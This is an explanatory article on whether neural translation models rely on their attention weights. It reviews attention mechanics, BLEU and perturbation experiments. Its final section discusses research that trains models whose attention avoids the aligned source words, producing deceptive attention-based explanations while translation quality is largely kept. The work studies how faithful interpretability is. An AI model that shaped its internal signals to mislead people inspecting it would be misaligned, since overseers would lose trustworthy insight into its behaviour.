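# Do neural translation models depend on their attention weights?

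## What are attention weights in a translation model, and what would it mean to depend on them?

A neural translation model is a neural network that has learned to translate from examples, often millions of sentences paired with human translations. Since the mid-2010s, most of these models have had an attention mechanism. For each output word, this mechanism gives every word of the source sentence a number between 0 and 1, called its attention weight. The weight sets how much that source word's representation contributes to producing the output word. Anyone with access to the model can plot the weights as a grid, with source words along one side and output words along the other. Researchers have often read these grids as a record of which source words the model used.

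That reading assumes that the output depends on the weights, meaning that changing them would change the translation. Whether this is true varies with the kind of network, when the weights are changed, and what "depend" means.

### Producing a sentence word by word

The classic translation network has two parts. The encoder turns each word of the source sentence into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that represents the word in its context. The decoder produces the translation one word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, given the source sentence and the translation so far. The simplest method is to append the most probable word and run the decoder again, until it produces a symbol that marks the end of the sentence.

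Neubig (2017), in *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models*, calculates the probability of the sentence "she went home" by multiplying the probabilities of "she", of "went" after "she", of "home" after "she went", and of the end symbol after all three words. A translation model does the same calculation, but each probability also depends on the source sentence. The model therefore predicts each word from both the source sentence and the translation so far. Sometimes the translation so far is nearly enough. After "is riding a", for example, "bike" is a good guess even without the source sentence.

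The first encoder-decoder networks passed the source to the decoder as a single vector of fixed size, however long the sentence was. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this vector was a bottleneck and introduced attention to avoid it. Their network without attention did badly on long sentences. In a sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients, it translated "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital" into French that means "based on his state of health". The network with attention translated the phrase correctly. On a test set of 3,003 English sentences translated into French, the score rose from 17.82 to 26.75 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. Not all of that gain is due to attention, since the new network also had a second encoder that processed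 the sentence backwards. Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, provide a cleaner comparison. They added attention to an English-German system without changing anything else, and BLEU rose from 14.0 to 16.8.

### The formulas

Attention takes three steps. Write $h_j$ for the encoder's vector at source position $j$, and $s$ for the decoder's state, the vector that summarises where the translation has got to. For target word number $t$, the model computes a score for each source position, turns the scores into weights, and uses the weights to form a sum:

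$$e_{tj} = \mathrm{score}(s, h_j), \qquad \alpha_{tj} = \frac{\exp(e_{tj})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{tk})}, \qquad c_t = \sum_j \alpha_{tj}\, h_j$$

The middle formula, the softmax, makes every weight positive and makes the weights add up to 1. The last formula gives the context vector, $c_t$, which is all that the decoder receives from this operation. To compute the score, Bahdanau and colleagues used a small neural network with the two vectors as input. Luong and colleagues also tried the plain dot product, $s^\top h_j$, and a version with a learned matrix in between, $s^\top W h_j$. In each case, the model learns to compute the score along with everything else from sentence pairs alone, without a list of which word translates which.

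Take the German phrase "ein rotes Hemd" (a red shirt), and suppose that the decoder has produced "a" and that "red" should come next. The aligned source word, meaning the source word that the next target word translates, is "rotes". To keep the arithmetic small, let vectors have two numbers each: (1, 0) for "ein", (0, 3) for "rotes", (2, 0) for "Hemd", and (1, 1) for the decoder's state. The dot products give scores of 1, 3 and 2. Their exponentials are 2.72, 20.09 and 7.39, which add up to 30.19, so the weights are 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245. The context vector is then

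$$0.090\,(1,0) + 0.665\,(0,3) + 0.245\,(2,0) = (0.58,\ 2.00).$$

The largest weight falls on "rotes", as one would hope. The rest of the decoder receives only the weighted sum, the two numbers 0.58 and 2.00, and not the weights themselves. If the three encoder vectors had been nearly alike, almost any weights would have given almost the same sum.

### Three designs, and how the source gets through each

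How much a model can rely on its attention weights depends on what other routes lead from the source sentence to the output. The three main designs differ a good deal in these routes.

Recurrent models, such as the one Bahdanau and colleagues built, compute a state for each word from the state before it. The decoder's state at step $t$ is a function of its previous state, the previous target word and the context vector. Attention from the decoder to the encoder's vectors is called cross-attention. Information about the source also reaches the decoder through its initial state, which in this network comes from the final state of the backward encoder. That encoder has by then processed the whole sentence from the last word to the first, so the decoder has a summary of the source before the model computes any attention weights. The decoder's state also carries information forward from step to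 step. Information from the context vector at the third word can still influence the sixth, whatever the weights are by then.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed recurrence and built a network, the Transformer, in which attention does all the movement of information between positions. Its encoder uses self-attention, that is, attention among the positions of one sequence, so each source word's vector becomes a blend that includes its neighbours. Its decoder uses self-attention over the target words so far and cross-attention over the encoder's output. Each attention computation multiplies its input vectors by learned matrices to get queries, keys and values. Queries and keys give the scores, and the weights then multiply the values:

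$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The dot products tend to grow with $d_k$, so the division keeps them in a range where training works. Since the weights multiply values, a large weight on a value vector of very small magnitude adds little to the sum.

Each layer of the Transformer runs several such computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices and weights. The original model had six decoder layers with eight cross-attention heads in each, so it computed 48 sets of weights over the source for every target word. A source word such as *rotes* therefore has 48 attention weights for each target word, and anyone who draws a single grid must average over the heads or choose among them.

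A Transformer decoder starts from the target words alone, with no state from the encoder, so source information can reach it only through cross-attention. If every cross-attention head is shut off from the first word on, the decoder becomes a model of the target language with no access to the sentence it should translate. Changing cross-attention at only one step is less drastic, because decoder self-attention can still pick up source content that cross-attention brought in at earlier target positions. The earlier target words also provide evidence of what the source contained.

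The third design, the decoder-only language model behind most chatbots, has no encoder and no cross-attention. It translates by continuing a text. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Decoder-only*, write its input as one sequence $[c, x, y]$, where $c$ is the prompt, $x$ is the source sentence and $y$ is the translation so far. One stack of self-attention layers processes the whole sequence, and each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The vector for "rotes" can therefore contain information from "ein" but not from "Hemd".

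In cross-attention, the weights on the source words add up to 1 by construction. In a decoder-only model, the prompt, the source and the translation so far share that total, so the attention mass on the source (the share of attention that falls on the source words) can be large or tiny. Source content can also reach the translation in two steps. *Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts with "Q:" before each source sentence and "A:" before its translation. The vector at "A:" can gather content from the source in one layer, and the translation can draw on that vector in the next, with little direct weight on any source word.

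Recurrent translators are now mostly of historical interest, but the other two designs are both in use. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), the encoder-decoder remains standard in machine translation, while decoder-only models increasingly take over its work. The shift has gone further among the strongest systems. In *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation*, Shang, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a translator for 46 languages from an open language model and found it competitive with Google Translate and Gemini 3 Pro. Luo and colleagues built a hybrid that uses a language model as the encoder and keeps a small conventional decoder with cross-attention. It matched or beat a range of baselines and ran 2.4 to 6.5 times faster.

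### Why people read the weights as explanations

Part of the reason is how Bahdanau and colleagues, who invented the weights, presented them. They described $\alpha_{tj}$ as the probability that the target word translates source word $j$, and also as a reflection of that source word's importance for the next output. Their grids of weights looked convincing. The French for "European Economic Area" is "zone économique européenne", which reverses the word order. Without anyone having programmed it, the large weights followed the reversal, matching "zone" with "Area", "économique" with "Economic" and "européenne" with "European".

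The weights were also used to replace unknown words. Early models had small vocabularies and produced a placeholder for any word outside them. Neubig's tutorial describes the standard fix, which was to replace the placeholder with the source word that had the largest weight at that step, or with its dictionary translation. The tutorial also states that a larger weight means more impact on the next word. Vaswani and colleagues hoped that self-attention might make models more interpretable, and reported that many heads seemed to follow the syntax of the sentence.

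None of this is silly. But a grid that matches a bilingual speaker's intuition shows that the weights line up with translation pairs. It does not show that the output would have been different under other weights. At least three claims tend to run together here:

1. The output needs an attention mechanism, some weighted sum of source vectors at each step.
2. The output needs the particular weights that the model learned.
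3. The output needs the source words that get high weight.

We can test each of them with the shirt example. Setting all the weights to zero makes the context vector (0, 0). If "red" still comes out, the model did not need attention at that step. Giving every source word the same weight, one third, changes the context vector from (0.58, 2.00) to (1, 1). If "red" still comes out, some access to the source may be necessary, but the learned weights are not. A third test removes only the weight on "rotes" and uses the softmax to redistribute it between the other two words. The context vector is then (1.73, 0), which contains nothing from the position of the word that "red" translates.

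A real model can depend on its attention mechanism without depending on the particular weights it learned. *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar, 2019) gives an example from a recurrent model translating a German sentence about making material accessible to everyone. When the model produces "accessible", its largest weight is on "verfügbar", the aligned source word. The researchers removed that weight and put the largest one on "alle" (everyone). The model still produced "accessible", so the learned weights were not necessary for this word. But when the researchers set all the weights to zero across their test data, the model produced none of its original content words (words that carry meaning, such as "bike", rather than function words such as "the").

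BLEU gains from attention support only the claim about the mechanism. Luong and colleagues, for example, gained 2.8 points with a version that computes its weights from the decoder's state alone, so a model can benefit from attention without comparing that state with the encoder's vectors. Such weights may still be sensible, because the decoder's state holds some information about the source and about how far the translation has progressed.

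The claim about source words is also ambiguous, because it could be about moving the weight off the position of "rotes" or about deleting "rotes" from the sentence. If deleting the word changes "red" but moving the weight doesn't, the output depends on the word but not on the weight on it. The word's content reached the output by another route, for instance inside the vector of a neighbouring word. So the model may have written "red" because of "rotes" without depending on the weight that an attention grid shows for that word.

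### Changing a finished model, or training one to cope

An experimenter can change attention at inference time, when the model is already trained and can't adapt, or during training, when the model's other parts can adjust to the change. These two kinds of experiment can give opposite results for what looks like the same change, and both results can be correct.

A translation model can give its decoder nothing from the source except the encoder's final state. Bahdanau and colleagues trained a model of roughly this kind, their baseline without attention, and it reached 17.82 BLEU. Moradi and colleagues took a model already trained with attention and used the last encoder state as its context vector at every step, which changed almost all the content words in its output. The languages and data differ, so the comparison is loose, but it is plausible, as Moradi and colleagues suggest, that a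 model trained with attention spreads the content of the sentence over all the encoder's vectors, so the last one no longer summarizes the whole.

When a change at inference time damages the output, the cause is ambiguous. The change may have removed information that the output needed, or it may have given the decoder a vector unlike any that occurred in training. In the shirt example, (1.73, 0) could be a bad input only because it is unfamiliar to the decoder. An unchanged output is much better evidence, because if a finished model produces the same word under very different weights, that word did not need the original ones. If a model is instead trained without some part of attention and learns to translate well, then good translation is possible without that part, but this is little evidence about whether an ordinary model, trained with that part in place, uses it. If quality drops even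 after training, the missing part supplied something that the rest of that network could not replace.

How long a change lasts also matters. Moradi and colleagues changed the weights for one target word at a time and left the translation up to that point untouched, so the decoder's state still carried what normal attention had brought in at earlier steps. A change that lasts for the whole sentence is a harsher test, because each word it damages becomes part of the input for the next.

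### Measuring the damage with BLEU

Most of these experiments report results in BLEU, an automatic evaluation method that Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) proposed in *Bleu*. BLEU compares an output with one or more human translations, called references, by matching n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. For each $n$ from 1 to 4, the precision $p_n$ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference. Credit for each n-gram is capped at the number of times it occurs in a reference, so that an output can't score well by repeating words. For example, if the reference contains "a" three times, an output of ten copies of "a" gets credit for three of them, and $p_1$ is 3/10.

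Precision alone would reward very short outputs, so there is also a brevity penalty, BP. It equals 1 when the output is at least as long as the reference. When the output is shorter, with $c$ words against the reference's $r$, it equals $\exp(1 - r/c)$. BLEU is the penalty times the geometric mean of the four precisions, and authors usually multiply the result by 100:

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = 100 \times \mathrm{BP} \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

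Suppose the reference is "a man in a red shirt is riding a bike" and the output differs only in having "blue" for "red". Any sequence containing "blue" fails to match, so the precisions are 9/10 for single words, 7/9 for pairs, 5/8 for triples and 3/7 for runs of four. Their product is 0.1875, and the fourth root of that is 0.658. Both sentences have ten words, so the brevity penalty is 1 and BLEU is about 65.8. The one wrong word lowers the score by about 34 points, and "crimson" would lower it by the same amount, despite being close in meaning to "red".

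If the model had left out the colour, the remaining nine words would have had precisions of 9/9, 7/8, 5/7 and 3/6, with a geometric mean of 0.748. The brevity penalty for nine words against ten is 0.895, which lowers the score to 66.9.

In practice, researchers add up the matches and the n-gram counts over the whole test set and divide once, rather than averaging such sentence scores, as Papineni and colleagues explain in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (2002). The result also depends on how the software splits text into words. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018), Post found differences of up to 1.8 points for the same output under common settings, so a one-point gap between two papers may not reflect any difference in translation quality.

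BLEU measures how closely a model's output matches a human translation. Comparing the altered model's output with the unaltered model's output is a more direct way to measure the effect of an inference-time change. The preservation rate is the share of output words that stay the same. If the change turns "red" into "blue" and leaves the other nine words intact, the preservation rate is 90%, regardless of the human translation.

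## What happens when the attention weights of a trained model are changed?

In 2019, several research groups changed the attention weights of trained models and ran the models again. Text classifiers often gave the same answer, but translation models produced output with BLEU scores near zero. However, when researchers changed the weights for only one word of a translation, the model still produced the same word in many cases.

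### The dispute over text classifiers

A text classifier assigns a label to a text, such as "positive" or "negative" for a movie review. The classifiers in this dispute have a recurrent encoder, one set of attention weights and a final layer that turns the weighted sum into a probability for each label. They have no decoder and produce only one output per text.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained such classifiers and then changed the weights while keeping everything else fixed, including the encoder's vectors. In one negative review, the word "waste" had a large weight, which seemed to explain why the classifier gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. They constructed other weights that favoured words like "was", and the output was still 0.01. When they shuffled the weights at random, the median change in the output was only 0.006. For each text,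 they also searched for the weights that differed most from the learned ones while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For many texts, they found weights whose difference from the learned ones was close to the largest possible.

One exception was the task of recognising diabetes patients from hospital discharge notes, where a few words reveal the diagnosis. When the classifier had labelled a patient as diabetic, changing the weights changed the prediction a lot.

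*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tested a gentler change, removing the largest weight and rescaling the others to add up to 1. Without rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero in a way that never happens in training. In 84 to 90% of the test documents, depending on the dataset, neither this change nor removing a random weight altered the classifier's choice among five or ten labels. This is probably partly because documents repeat the same evidence. A question about sport, for example, may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it. The recurrent encoder also seems to spread the evidence over many vectors, since classifiers without an encoder changed their decisions after losing a much smaller share of the weights.

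Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, showed why this makes the weights so easy to replace. The final layer of these classifiers is linear, with a matrix $W$ and a constant $b$, and the weights add up to 1, so

$$W\Big(\sum_j \alpha_j h_j\Big) + b = \sum_j \alpha_j\,(W h_j + b).$$

The score for the text is therefore a weighted average of the scores each vector would get on its own. If nearly all the vectors favour the same label, any weights will give roughly the same answer. When news articles were sorted into two topics, individual vectors, taken alone, gave the predicted label an average probability of about 0.89. This reasoning does not carry over to a translation decoder, which combines the context vector with its own state and has to pick one word out of tens of thousands.

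Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to how Jain and Wallace obtained their alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights using parameters learned jointly with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and chose new weights separately for each text, with no guarantee that any single network would produce them.

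Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the tasks needed learned attention weights. They trained classifiers that gave every word the same weight and compared them with classifiers that learned their weights, using F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall. With uniform weights, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news topics and from 0.942 to 0.934 on telling hockey posts from baseball posts. It fell further on diabetes, from 0.775 to 0.706. If a network can learn a task just as well with uniform weights, experiments on its attention weights reveal little about tasks that need learned ones.

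Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained a second network to match the first one's predictions while producing weights as different as possible. The results partly supported Jain and Wallace. On movie reviews, the second network reached an F1 of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, with weights that differed by 0.405 on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69. But Wiegreffe and Pinter also used each set of weights, fixed, in a simple model that scores every word without its context. On the movie reviews, this model reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original weights, but only 0.700 with weights from a more extreme version of the second network. Unlike the original weights, the alternatives mostly had not picked out informative words.

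Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to translation in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*. They took maps of how much each source word contributed to each target word in a trained translation model, and fed them into the attention of a smaller, untrained Transformer. Maps made from the first model's attention were among the three kinds that raised BLEU most. The maps drew on the finished translation, so the scores are useful for comparing the maps but don't measure ordinary translation quality. The scores also don't show whether the first model depended on its attention weights, because a map can help a new model learn which words go together even if the first model would have produced the same output without those weights.

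The wider dispute was still unresolved in 2026, according to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026). *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side. The dispute is hard to settle partly because the answer varies. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, found that how well attention identifies the words a classifier needs depends on both the model and the task. Most of the early evidence came from simple recurrent classifiers, and Jain and Wallace left translation out of their study.

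### Why a classifier's attention resembles a gate

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, offered a reason to expect translation to behave differently. In a recurrent classifier the score of each word is

$$e_j = c^\top \tanh(W h_j + b),$$

where $W$, $b$ and $c$ are learned and stay the same for every text. The score depends on nothing except the word's own vector. Attention then works much like a gate, a learned multiplier that turns some vectors up and others down. (The match is not exact, because the softmax also divides by a total over the whole text.) A network can plausibly manage without such a gate, since its encoder can learn to make the vectors of unimportant words harmless in the first place.

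In a translation model, the score also depends on the decoder's state, which changes at each step. In "ein rotes Hemd", for example, "rotes" should have a large weight when "red" comes next and a small one when "shirt" comes next, and a fixed multiplier can't provide both. The encoder can't build the choice into its vectors either, because it runs only once, before the decoder has produced anything.

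This explains well why a classifier can learn to do without chosen weights, but it explains less well why finished classifiers tolerate changes to them. That tolerance also has limits. When Vashishth and colleagues trained a movie-review classifier with uniform weights, its accuracy fell by 0.8 points from 90.7. When they imposed uniform weights on a classifier that was already trained, accuracy fell by 6.3 points. Tutek and Šnajder found larger losses on the hockey and baseball posts, where uniform weights at inference lowered F1 (on a scale of 100) by 9.8 or 35.2 points, depending on how the classifier computed its attention scores. So a network trained with chosen weights can depend on them even if it could have learned the task without them.

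Vashishth and colleagues also tested tasks with two input texts, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. With uniform weights, accuracy fell from 75.7% to 33.9%, about the level of guessing among three labels, even when the network had been trained with uniform weights. The design of the network made this drop close to inevitable, because the second sentence could affect the output only through the weights, and fixing them removed its influence completely. The drop therefore supports their argument less than its size suggests. Translation is a fairer test, because the decoder can still use its own state and the words it has already produced.

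### Changing the weights for a whole translation

For translation, Vashishth and colleagues trained recurrent English-German models on Multi30k, a dataset of image captions, and on News Commentary. Some models computed attention scores with a small network, as Bahdanau and colleagues had done, and others with a dot product. The researchers replaced the learned weights with uniform weights, with random numbers between 0 and 1 rescaled to add up to 1, or with the same learned weights shuffled among the source words. The first row of the table gives BLEU with the learned weights, and the other rows give the change from that score.

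| | Multi30k, small network | Multi30k, dot product | News Commentary, small network | News Commentary, dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 31.3 | 31.5 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| Uniform at inference only | −29.4 | −29.7 | −11.8 | −12.0 |
| Random at inference only | −29.4 | −29.8 | −11.9 | −12.0 |
| Shuffled at inference only | −29.7 | −30.1 | −12.1 | −12.2 |
| Uniform in training and inference | −10.4 | −10.6 | −8.7 | −8.8 |
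| Random in training and inference | −10.1 | −10.3 | −8.8 | −8.9 |

Using uniform weights at inference reduced the first Multi30k model's BLEU score from 31.3 to 1.9. A model trained with uniform weights from the start scored 20.9 on the same test, although its decoder could not single out source words either. Much of the first model's drop must therefore have occurred because its decoder had learned to work with selective weights and could not use an evenly blended vector. The 10.4-point gap between the original model and the one trained with uniform weights is a better estimate of what choosing the weights at each step adds to this kind of network.

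That estimate depends heavily on the data. On News Commentary, training with uniform weights recovered only 3.1 of the 11.8 points, leaving the model at 3.9 BLEU. A likely reason is that captions are short and resemble one another, so an average over all the source vectors keeps a good deal of information about the sentence, while an average over a long news sentence loses more. The News Commentary models were also weak to begin with.

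The random weights add less evidence than they seem to. Ten random numbers between 0 and 1, rescaled to sum to 1, average 0.1 and seldom go far above 0.2. This is close to uniform weighting with some noise, which would explain why the rows for random and uniform weights hardly differ. Shuffling instead keeps the large weights but moves them to arbitrary words, and it did slightly more damage in every case.

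Vashishth and colleagues then turned to a Transformer trained on a larger English-German dataset. They shuffled the weights in one layer, then in two, and so on, separately for the encoder, the decoder and the cross-attention between them. BLEU fell most when they shuffled the cross-attention or the first step of the decoder. They say this is because shuffling almost stops the flow of information from encoder to decoder. It might be more accurate to say that shuffling scrambles the information, since the shuffled weights still add up to 1 and source content keeps arriving, but from the wrong positions.

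### Changing the weights for one word

These changes all lasted for the whole sentence, whereas Moradi and colleagues changed the weights for one word at a time. Their recurrent German-English model produced 139,465 words and symbols on the test set, of which 68% were function words (a group in which they included punctuation and the end-of-sentence symbol). For each word or symbol, they checked whether the model would still have produced it with different weights.

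| Change at one step | Function words preserved | Content words preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Weights shuffled, so that a different source word has the largest | 33% | 6% |
| Uniform weights | 53% | 11% |
| Largest weight removed, the rest rescaled | 52% | 15% |
| Preserved in at least one of the three tests above | 68% | 21% |
| All weights zero | 9% | 0% |
| Final encoder vector only | 20% | 2% |
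| Only the source word with the largest weight | 71% | 83% |
| Largest weight kept, the others made equal | 86% | 86% |

About 40% of all words, function and content words combined, stayed the same when the attention weights were made uniform. This is compatible with the near-zero BLEU scores that Vashishth and colleagues reported, because BLEU counts matching runs of consecutive words and early errors lead to later ones.

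Moradi and colleagues concluded that attention weights cannot reliably explain a translation model's decisions. The table supports this for function words. Words such as "of" (87% preserved in at least one of the three tests) and "to" (86%) follow largely from the English before them. The content words "bit" (88%), "course" (87%) and "states" (73%) were also usually preserved, presumably because "a little", "of" and "United" leave few alternatives. "Really" and "just", which a speaker can add almost anywhere, were preserved in only 37% and 29% of cases.

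For content words in general, though, the same table is mostly evidence that the model depends on its attention weights. Removing the largest weight changed 85% of them, and giving the decoder only the vector with the largest weight preserved 83%. The model usually needed that one vector to produce a word like "bike", and how it divided the remaining weight among the other source words hardly mattered. Adding the other vectors in equal shares raised the preservation rate by only three points for content words, compared with a rise from 71% to 86% for function words.

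Moradi and colleagues correctly describe the 68% and 21% as lower bounds, because weights they did not try might have preserved more words. An error in the other direction is also possible, since some words may have changed only because the altered vector was unlike those the decoder was trained on.

The test with all weights at zero probably suffers from this problem. Only commas survived it, which Moradi and colleagues took as a sign that the decoder is very good at predicting commas without attention. The output contained about 95,000 function words, of which 8,582, or 9%, were commas. Since the preservation rate for function words was also 9%, practically every comma survived, compared with 85% in the three milder tests. The decoder would produce exactly this pattern if it responded to a vector of zeros with a comma at almost every step. In that case, the 0% preservation rate for content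 words is weak evidence about how much source information those words need. Serrano and Smith had rescaled their weights to avoid this sort of artefact.

The symbol that ends the sentence was among the most robust outputs. It stayed the same in at least one of the three milder tests in 94% of cases (6,364 of 6,748). Moradi and colleagues relate this to earlier findings that some decoder units track the translation's length. They infer that attention weights do not help explain why a model stopped too early.

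The 94% for the end symbol may have a simpler explanation. The end symbol usually follows a full stop or a question mark, when there is little else left to produce. The full stop itself stayed the same in only 60% of cases, so it depends more on the attention weights. If a translation ends too soon, the step to inspect may therefore be the one that produced the full stop.

### Does a second set of weights refute the first?

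Moradi and colleagues argue that if the attention weights justify an output word, the model should not give the same output when the weights point to a different source word. The weights behind "accessible" fail this test, since the model still produced the word when the largest weight was on "alle" instead of "verfügbar".

Even when a model produces the same word with changed attention weights, the learned weights may still have produced that word when the model ran normally. Wiegreffe and Pinter make this point about classifiers, arguing that attention can provide *an* explanation without providing the only one.

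The two sets of weights may also conflict less than they appear to. In the German sentence, "alle" stands directly before "verfügbar". The backward half of the encoder computed the vector for "alle" just after processing "verfügbar", so this vector may well have contained the information the decoder needed.

Another objection is that the model never produces the second set of weights itself. The decoder's state and the encoder's vectors completely determine the weights at each step, so the trained model can't place its largest weight on "alle" unless one of these changes. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this limitation, writing that their alternative weights might be unlikely under the network's own parameters. Madsen and colleagues go further, arguing that if no input could lead to the altered weights, the output under those weights provides little evidence about whether the real ones reflect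 how the model works.

The objection weakens the argument that a model depends on its learned weights because changing them damages its output. It therefore applies to the 89% of content words that changed under uniform weights and to the collapse on Multi30k. It has little bearing on whether "accessible" depends on the learned weights, because changing them did not change that word.

An attention grid is supposed to show what happened in the ordinary run, so an experiment that replaces the weights cannot establish that the learned weights explain nothing. The grid is still a poor guide to what the model would have produced with different weights. Moving the weight away from "verfügbar" does not remove "accessible" from the translation, and similar changes also leave in place at least a fifth of the content words and two thirds of the function words in the study. Tutek and Šnajder therefore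 consider fragility a strength in a network, because the actual weights reveal more when fewer sets of weights fit the output. They trained classifiers to be more fragile in this sense, and Moradi and colleagues later pursued a similar aim in translation.

One way to answer the objection is to train a network to produce the unusual weights itself, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did with classifiers. Madsen and colleagues see a drawback in this too, because a network trained for a different objective is not the one whose weights were in question. The corresponding experiment for translation is to train a model whose attention avoids the aligned source words and measure how well it translates.

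## Does translation quality survive when a model learns to give the aligned source words little attention?

Translation models lose almost no quality when training mildly discourages attention to the aligned source words, but they lose some when training discourages it strongly. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, tested this with recurrent models that translate English image captions into German. Habacker, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Reproducing Learning to Deceive With Attention-Based Explanations*, later repeated the experiment and got similar BLEU scores, but one of their attention values was very different from the original.

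### The experiment on image captions

The network resembled the one that Bahdanau and colleagues built. Its encoder and decoder were GRUs (gated recurrent units), a common kind of recurrent network in which learned gates control how much of the old state each new word overwrites. It was trained on about 29,000 sentence pairs from the Multi30k captions and tested on 1,000.

These captions have no human word alignments, so the researchers used fast_align, a program that estimates which words correspond by analyzing a collection of translated sentences. When the model should produce "rotes" from "a red shirt", the aligned source word is "red", and training discouraged weight on "red" at that step. At the next step, when the model should produce "Hemd", the aligned word is "shirt", and the model was free to put weight on "red". Because "red" stayed in the sentence throughout, the experiment tests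 whether the model needs weight on the aligned word, not whether it needs the word to be in the sentence.

Pruthi and colleagues trained models under weak and strong pressure of this kind. For comparison, they trained models with ordinary attention, with uniform weights, and with no attention, where the decoder gets only a single encoder vector. The table gives averages over five runs with different random starting values. "Gain kept" is the share of ordinary attention's BLEU advantage over no attention that a model retains.

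| | BLEU, Pruthi and colleagues | Mass on aligned words | Gain kept | BLEU, Habacker and colleagues | Mass on aligned words | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 24.4 | 20.6% | 100% | 24.9 | 24.5% | 100% |
| Weak pressure | 23.7 | 7.0% | 93% | 24.3 | 16.8% | 93% |
| Strong pressure | 20.6 | 1.1% | 60% | 21.1 | 1.4% | 58% |
| Uniform weights | 18.5 | 5.9% | 38% | 18.4 | 6.0% | 28% |
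| No attention | 14.9 | 0% | 0% | 15.9 | – | 0% |

In the original experiment, attention raised BLEU by 9.5 points, from 14.9 to 24.4. The model under weak pressure scored 23.7, so it kept 8.8 points of that gain, or about 93%. The model under strong pressure kept 5.7 points, or 60%.

Pruthi and colleagues describe the original performance as preserved. That is fair under weak pressure, where the loss of 0.7 points is smaller than the standard deviation across runs (about 1.1 points for ordinary attention and 1.0 under weak pressure). But under strong pressure, the score fell by 3.8 points in both the original experiment and the reproduction. The model still keeps 84% of its score (20.6 against 24.4), but that figure understates the loss, because a model with no attention at all keeps 61% on these captions.

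The result holds for accuracy as well as BLEU. Habacker and colleagues obtained the original team's unpublished figures for accuracy, the share of output words that match the reference word by word. Ordinary attention scored 37.0%, weak pressure 36.3%, strong pressure 33.8% and no attention 29.7%. The model under weak pressure therefore kept about 90% of the gain from attention, and the model under strong pressure kept about 56%.

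### Less weight than chance, but better translations

In the original experiment, uniform weights, which favor no source word over another, gave the aligned words 5.9% of the attention. The model under weak pressure gave them only slightly more, 7.0%, but scored 5.2 BLEU points higher. Its attention must have been selecting something useful, mostly other than the aligned words.

The reproduction casts doubt on this comparison. Habacker and colleagues used the original code and random seeds, but under weak pressure the attention mass on aligned words fell only from 24.5% to 16.8%. This is a reduction of about a third, compared with two thirds in the original. It is not very surprising that a model keeps its quality when it also keeps most of its attention on the aligned words. The runs differed a good deal, with a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points, but not enough to bring 16.8% near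 7.0%. The weak case is therefore good evidence that mild pressure lowers quality only a little, but much weaker evidence that a model can do without the weights on aligned words.

The result under strong pressure holds up better. In both experiments, the aligned words got less than a quarter of the attention that uniform weights would have given them, yet the model translated better than with uniform weights, by 2.1 BLEU points in the original and 2.7 in the reproduction. The original runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points compared with 0.9 in the reproduction, so the 2.1-point gain would be weak evidence on its own. Because the two teams shared code, data and seeds, their agreement is stronger evidence against a chance result than against a peculiarity of the set-up.

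So this network translates better when it attends to well-chosen source positions other than the aligned word than when it blends source positions evenly, with the aligned word included. Pruthi and colleagues similarly conclude that attention contributes to learning beyond aligning words.

An average attention mass of 7.0% could mean that every aligned word gets 7%, or that one in ten gets 70% and the rest get nothing. In the second case, the model might still use ordinary attention for exactly those words that it cannot produce otherwise. Under strong pressure it could do this for very few words, since an average of 1.1% would allow a weight of 70% for only about one word in sixty.

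### Copying and reversing random symbols

Pruthi and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on artificial tasks: copying a sequence of symbols, reversing it, or swapping the symbols in each pair. The sequences were random, with up to 32 symbols from a vocabulary of 1,000. These tasks need no alignment program, because the task determines which input symbol each output symbol comes from. The table gives the share of correct output symbols, with the attention mass on the aligned input symbol in brackets.

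| | Swapping pairs | Copying | Reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 100.0% (94.5%) | 99.9% (98.8%) | 100.0% (94.1%) |
| Weak pressure | 99.9% (24.4%) | 100.0% (27.3%) | 100.0% (27.6%) |
| Strong pressure | 99.8% (0.03%) | 92.9% (0.02%) | 99.8% (0.01%) |
| Uniform weights | 97.8% (5.2%) | 93.8% (5.2%) | 88.1% (4.7%) |
| No attention | 96.4% (0%) | 84.1% (0%) | 84.1% (0%) |

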